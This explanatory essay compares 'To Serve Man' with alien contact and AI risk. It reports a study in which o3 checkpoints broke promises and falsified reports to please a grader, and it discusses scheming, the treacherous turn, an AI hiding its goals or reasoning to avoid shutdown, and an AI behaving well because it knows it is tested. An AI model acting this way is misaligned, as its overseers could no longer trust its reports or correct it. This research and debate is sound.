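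During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is to score well, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created situations in which these two goals lead to different actions.

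To separate them, the researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognize it as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding job only by breaking that promise.

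They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second task, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On neutral questions about coding style, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers.

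The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right one, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The documents took a lot of adjustment before they worked reliably, so if the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may be the reason. The tasks were short, and the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run.

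The method also can't show whether pleasing the grader is a final goal or a means to another, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, monitoring of the model's internal activity detected traces of awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

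## How the story has been applied to alien contact and AI

Writers have compared real aliens, Facebook, OpenAI and "experts" in general to the Kanamits. The comparison with real aliens is the most literal, and most scientists who have considered it doubt that aliens would cross the galaxy for meat.

### Would aliens eat people?

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts possible outcomes of contact into good, neutral and bad for humans. The first harm it lists from "selfish" aliens, which place intrinsic value only on themselves, is being eaten. It never names Knight's story, though it mentions *The War of the Worlds*, *District 9* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

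They take the idea seriously because predators are common on Earth, where eating another organism can be more efficient than making nutrients from scratch. But they give two reasons for doubt. The first is that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, come in left-handed and right-handed mirror-image forms, a property called chirality. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones, so an alien that evolved to digest right-handed ones might get little nourishment from a human. The second is that a society capable of interstellar travel has probably already solved its food problem through machine labor, artificial synthesis and conservation.

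The Kanamits clearly have no shortage of food or energy. They have nearly free electricity and a device that can double a field's yield, so if they eat humans, they must do it for the taste, just as people buy steak when they could live on beans.

When some people complained that the plaque on the Pioneer 10 probe gave away Earth's position, Carl Sagan replied in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) that aliens who found humans delicious would "need only sample one of us". They could work out which sequence of amino acids tasted so good and make the protein at home instead of shipping people across space. Accelerating a 70-kilogram person to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the electricity 800,000 American homes use in a year, and that excludes the energy needed to accelerate the ship and to brake. Kanamit power is so cheap that the expense might not deter them,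 but cheap power would also make synthetic meat cheaper.

These arguments are a good reason to start with a low probability for the farmer hypothesis, but they can't rule it out, because some diners care where their food comes from and pay extra for wild salmon. It is also impossible to list everything aliens might want from people. A sea lion could hardly guess why people keep it in captivity. Baum and colleagues quote a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that one reason is its ability to balance a ball on its nose.

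Baum and colleagues count aliens who end hunger, poverty and disease as the best case, and aliens who eat people as one of the bad ones. They don't discuss aliens who help people in order to eat them. The closest scenario in their paper is a malicious broadcaster who persuades humans to build something that looks harmless but turns out to be dangerous. Knight's story would be a useful addition to their list because its bad outcome looks like the best one for at least a year.

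Some writers on alien contact want people to be careful about what they send into space. Early messages might stick to mathematics and leave out human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon. Carl Sagan thought it was too late to hide, because radio broadcasts have been leaking from Earth since the 1920s. Both views can be right, because a leaked broadcast can reveal Earth's position without revealing the structure of human DNA.

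Sagan also points out that nobody can read the glyphs of Easter Island, which islanders wrote for one another or perhaps for the gods. Aliens who wanted humans to understand them would instead make their message as simple as they could. The Kanamits' speech at the United Nations is a message of that kind, but their book is more like the glyphs. This helps explain why the translators found the book so hard, and it supports Peter's hunch that it would be more candid than the speech.

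### Facebook, OpenAI and "servants or chefs"

In March 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its handling of personal data, the *Tryon Daily Bulletin*, a North Carolina newspaper, ran a short piece by Barbara L. Ricci, signed like a reader's letter. Ricci retells the episode, compares Facebook to the Kanamits and its users to the people queuing for the ship, and asks whether the reader is one of Mark Zuckerberg's suckers. She doesn't say what would correspond to the book or propose a remedy.

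The comparison is right that users' enjoyment is an instrumental goal for Facebook, which offers a free service and makes money from their attention. But advertisers also paid for the television broadcast of "To Serve Man", and few viewers felt exploited. A company can gain from its users without harming them, so Ricci's case depends on the misuse of the data, which she mentions only in passing.

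Maureen Dowd applied the story to AI in a December 2023 *New York Times* column headlined "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse" (*An opinion about AI*, 2023). The column, reprinted as *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse* (Dowd, 2023), calls the episode "the story of OpenAI". In her comparison, the Kanamits are the company's founders, and the reassuring title is their 2015 promise to run a nonprofit that would guard humanity against dangerous AI. When she interviewed them in 2016, Ilya Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." By 2023, she writes, Altman was running a for-profit outfit and "creating an AI cookbook". The board had just fired and reinstated him, which she found terrifying because it showed how much depended on a few quarrelling men.

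Dowd remembers the book as a gift the aliens hand to world leaders as a sign of peace. In the episode, a Kanamit leaves it behind. Her version fits the comparison with OpenAI better, because a company writes its mission statement for the public.

Dowd's column describes a different kind of betrayal from Knight's. The Kanamits' goal never changes, so the humans only need to find out what it is. OpenAI's founders may well have meant what they told Dowd in 2016 and changed course later, when they needed money. If so, even a perfect translation of their promise would not have protected anyone. Outsiders would have had to keep checking whether the company was keeping its promise, and they would have needed some way to hold it to that promise.

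Dowd complains that lawmakers are too slow and doesn't want the public face of AI to be a man with a sunny disposition, but she offers no detailed remedy. She also worries about the machines themselves, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who warned that AI could turn on people and manipulate them with what it had learned from books, including Machiavelli's.

In a 2026 post for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, the writer asks whether "we are dealing with servants or chefs". The writer complains that AI companies test too little because testing is slow and expensive, then release their systems and let users find the faults. The writer rejects the companies' excuse that nobody can know how these systems work, and wants developers to take responsibility for the safety of what they sell. In a letter to *The New York Times* some 26 years earlier, the same writer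 urged software makers to do the same.

The writer is too quick to dismiss the companies' ignorance, much of which is real. Even with good tools, the AI investigator in the *AuditBench* experiment often failed to find behaviors that researchers had planted. But the demand for responsibility holds even if the companies know no more than they admit. A restaurant that can't tell what is in its soup shouldn't serve it, and is still responsible if customers fall ill. The post is weaker on how to hold developers accountable, because the writer expects little from laws and regulations, and it's hard to see who would do it without them.

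A column in the Grant County Beat, a local news site, applies the story most broadly. In it, the Kanamits stand for a "cabal of elitists" who want a world run by AI and would manage people like cattle. Its author wants Americans to keep their liberty and govern themselves, and offers the Bible as a better cookbook. The column names no member of the cabal and cites nothing they have written, whereas Grigori, who was also suspicious, stole the Kanamits' book and read some of it before he accused them of planning to eat people.

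Dowd and the ISACA writer both mention the danger from AI itself, but in all these pieces the main suspects are human. This affects the remedy, because asking who profits, who owns the company and who pays for the damage makes sense if the makers are the Kanamits. But if the machine is the Kanamit, an honest maker may be as deceived as everyone else. OpenAI's founders could have kept every promise they made in 2015 and still built a system with goals they didn't intend, and their sincerity would be no evidence of what those goals were.

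### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Alignment researchers worry about an AI's own goals, but they seem to have made little use of Knight's story. Their closest idea is probably the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI with unwanted goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues those goals.

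Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains why an AI might behave this way even if it doesn't value deceit for its own sake. Power helps with almost any goal, and humans control a lot of it. A lab that knew its AI had bad goals wouldn't let it talk to customers, write security-critical code or influence important decisions. An AI that wants those opportunities therefore has a reason to hide its goals. Carlsmith adds that this makes safety harder to achieve with AI than with other technologies, since "Planes aren't trying to deceive you about when they will crash."

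Like the Kanamits, Bostrom's AI really does behave well, but only as long as that is useful to it. The Kanamits are strong from the day they land and feed people because they want well-fed people, whereas Bostrom's AI is useful to people because it needs their permission. The Kanamits' kindness to each passenger ends when that person boards the ship, but the AI's ends when the balance of power shifts, which might affect everyone at once. *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a premise closer to Knight's. In it, a fictional company called MegaAI builds a model whose purpose is to give "universal, helpful assistance".

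The difference in strength also leads to an objection to Knight's plot. Baum and colleagues think that humans would almost certainly lose a fight with any aliens who could get here, and that contact would go however the aliens wanted. If so, the Kanamits didn't need speeches, gifts or a lie-detector test, because they could have taken people by force.

One possible reason for powerful aliens to deceive humans rather than conquer them is that a war could kill or injure the people they want to eat. Farmers similarly prefer cattle that walk calmly to slaughter, even though they could overpower them.

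The objection still has some force. Suppose that only one in four human-eating species would give gifts, while nearly all benefactors would. The likelihood ratio of the gifts is then about a quarter instead of about 1, and a delegate who first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the Kanamits were farmers should lower her estimate to just under 3 per cent. On the earlier numbers, that is still too high for her to board the ship.

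It weakens the comparison with AI much less, because a system that its makers can switch off has a much better reason to deceive them than the Kanamits had.

### Appetite and indifference

The Kanamits want to eat humans, whereas the usual worry about advanced AI is that it will be indifferent to them. Arc magazine quotes the best-known version, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, cites Yudkowsky's similar fear of an AI that "does not care for us". In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes "alien digital minds" that have the same lack of concern for humans.

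The aliens in "To Serve Man" have reasons to keep humans healthy and breeding, as a farmer does with a herd, but an AI whose only use for humans was their atoms would not. A better fictional match for such an AI is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where the aliens have no need to fatten humans and, as Baum and colleagues recall, destroy Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass.

The Kanamits have much in common with an AI that is indifferent to people. Farmers don't usually hate their cattle, and the Kanamits show no sign of hating humans. Like the AI, they give human welfare no weight of its own, and they differ only in having a use for humans. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations and repair its hardware would have a use for them too. It would have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, much as the Kanamits do, until machines could do the work. Knight's story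 is a fair picture of that period, but it is misleading about what might come after, when the AI would no longer need people.

The remedies differ accordingly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, according to Arc. This goes far beyond the ISACA writer's call for responsibility for defects. Such a ban would make little sense if the only problem were that some makers are greedy.

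### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky has also warned against arguing from stories at all. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he objected to people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when they discuss the future of AI. Authors pick events because they make a good story, so an event in a film is no evidence that such things happen often, or ever. Knight needed a striking last line, and his story would have been poor if the book really had been a staff handbook, however likely that was.

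This is a good objection to the claim that AI will betray people because the Kanamits did. It doesn't apply to the more modest use of the story as a counterexample. People who reason that a stranger is kind because its gifts are good have overlooked a possibility, and one invented case is enough to illustrate it. In the delegate's calculation, the story can supply the farmer hypothesis but gives no basis for choosing between a starting probability of 10 per cent and one in a million.

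Baum and colleagues say that thinking through many alien contact scenarios trains people to recognize patterns, but they warn that a long list of harmful outcomes doesn't make harm likely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests how AI models behave using decisions that artificial characters make in science fiction, such as an AI's decision to hide its presence in John Scalzi's *The Android's Dream*. These tests can show that a model handles a situation badly even if the situation is rare or has never happened.

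Stories about AI might affect how often it misbehaves, because language models learn from text, including fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what training text says about AI can make a model more or less aligned. Its training documents included a summary of an invented film, *The Quiet Signal*, in which an AI under safety evaluation withholds part of its reasoning to keep running. Knight's story is about aliens, so it probably affects models less than stories about treacherous machines do.

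### Examining something people built

People can check AI as they build it, whereas the Kanamits arrive fully formed, with a history that nobody on Earth has seen. Shermer (2017), who founded *Skeptic* magazine, argues that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to add safeguards at each stage. He quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off.

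The part about slow progress no longer holds, but the rest is the best reason to think that people are better placed with AI than Chambers was with the Kanamits. Developers can copy a model, run it through the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and see what it does. They can also look inside it, though its internal numbers are even less like a message for human readers than the Kanamits' book was. Metro Silicon Valley quotes Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, as finding it "a little unnerving" that people are building machines they don't understand.

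Schmidt's question also assumes that somebody keeps looking, which Chambers didn't.

A capable AI might also realize that it is being tested. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma, whose developer, OpenMind, wants to know how she will behave after release. If Emma knows she is still in the laboratory, she can behave well there to improve her chances of release, even if she does not share OpenMind's aims. OpenMind therefore has a reason to make her believe that she has already been released.

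The people in Knight's story couldn't test the Kanamits by building a false Kanamit planet and watching what they did there. But to fool someone as intelligent as Emma, OpenMind would have to deceive her on a huge scale, mostly for other people's benefit. The paper argues that this would be wrong if she is the kind of being that people can wrong. The test also works only while she believes what she sees, so a more capable AI requires a more elaborate deception.
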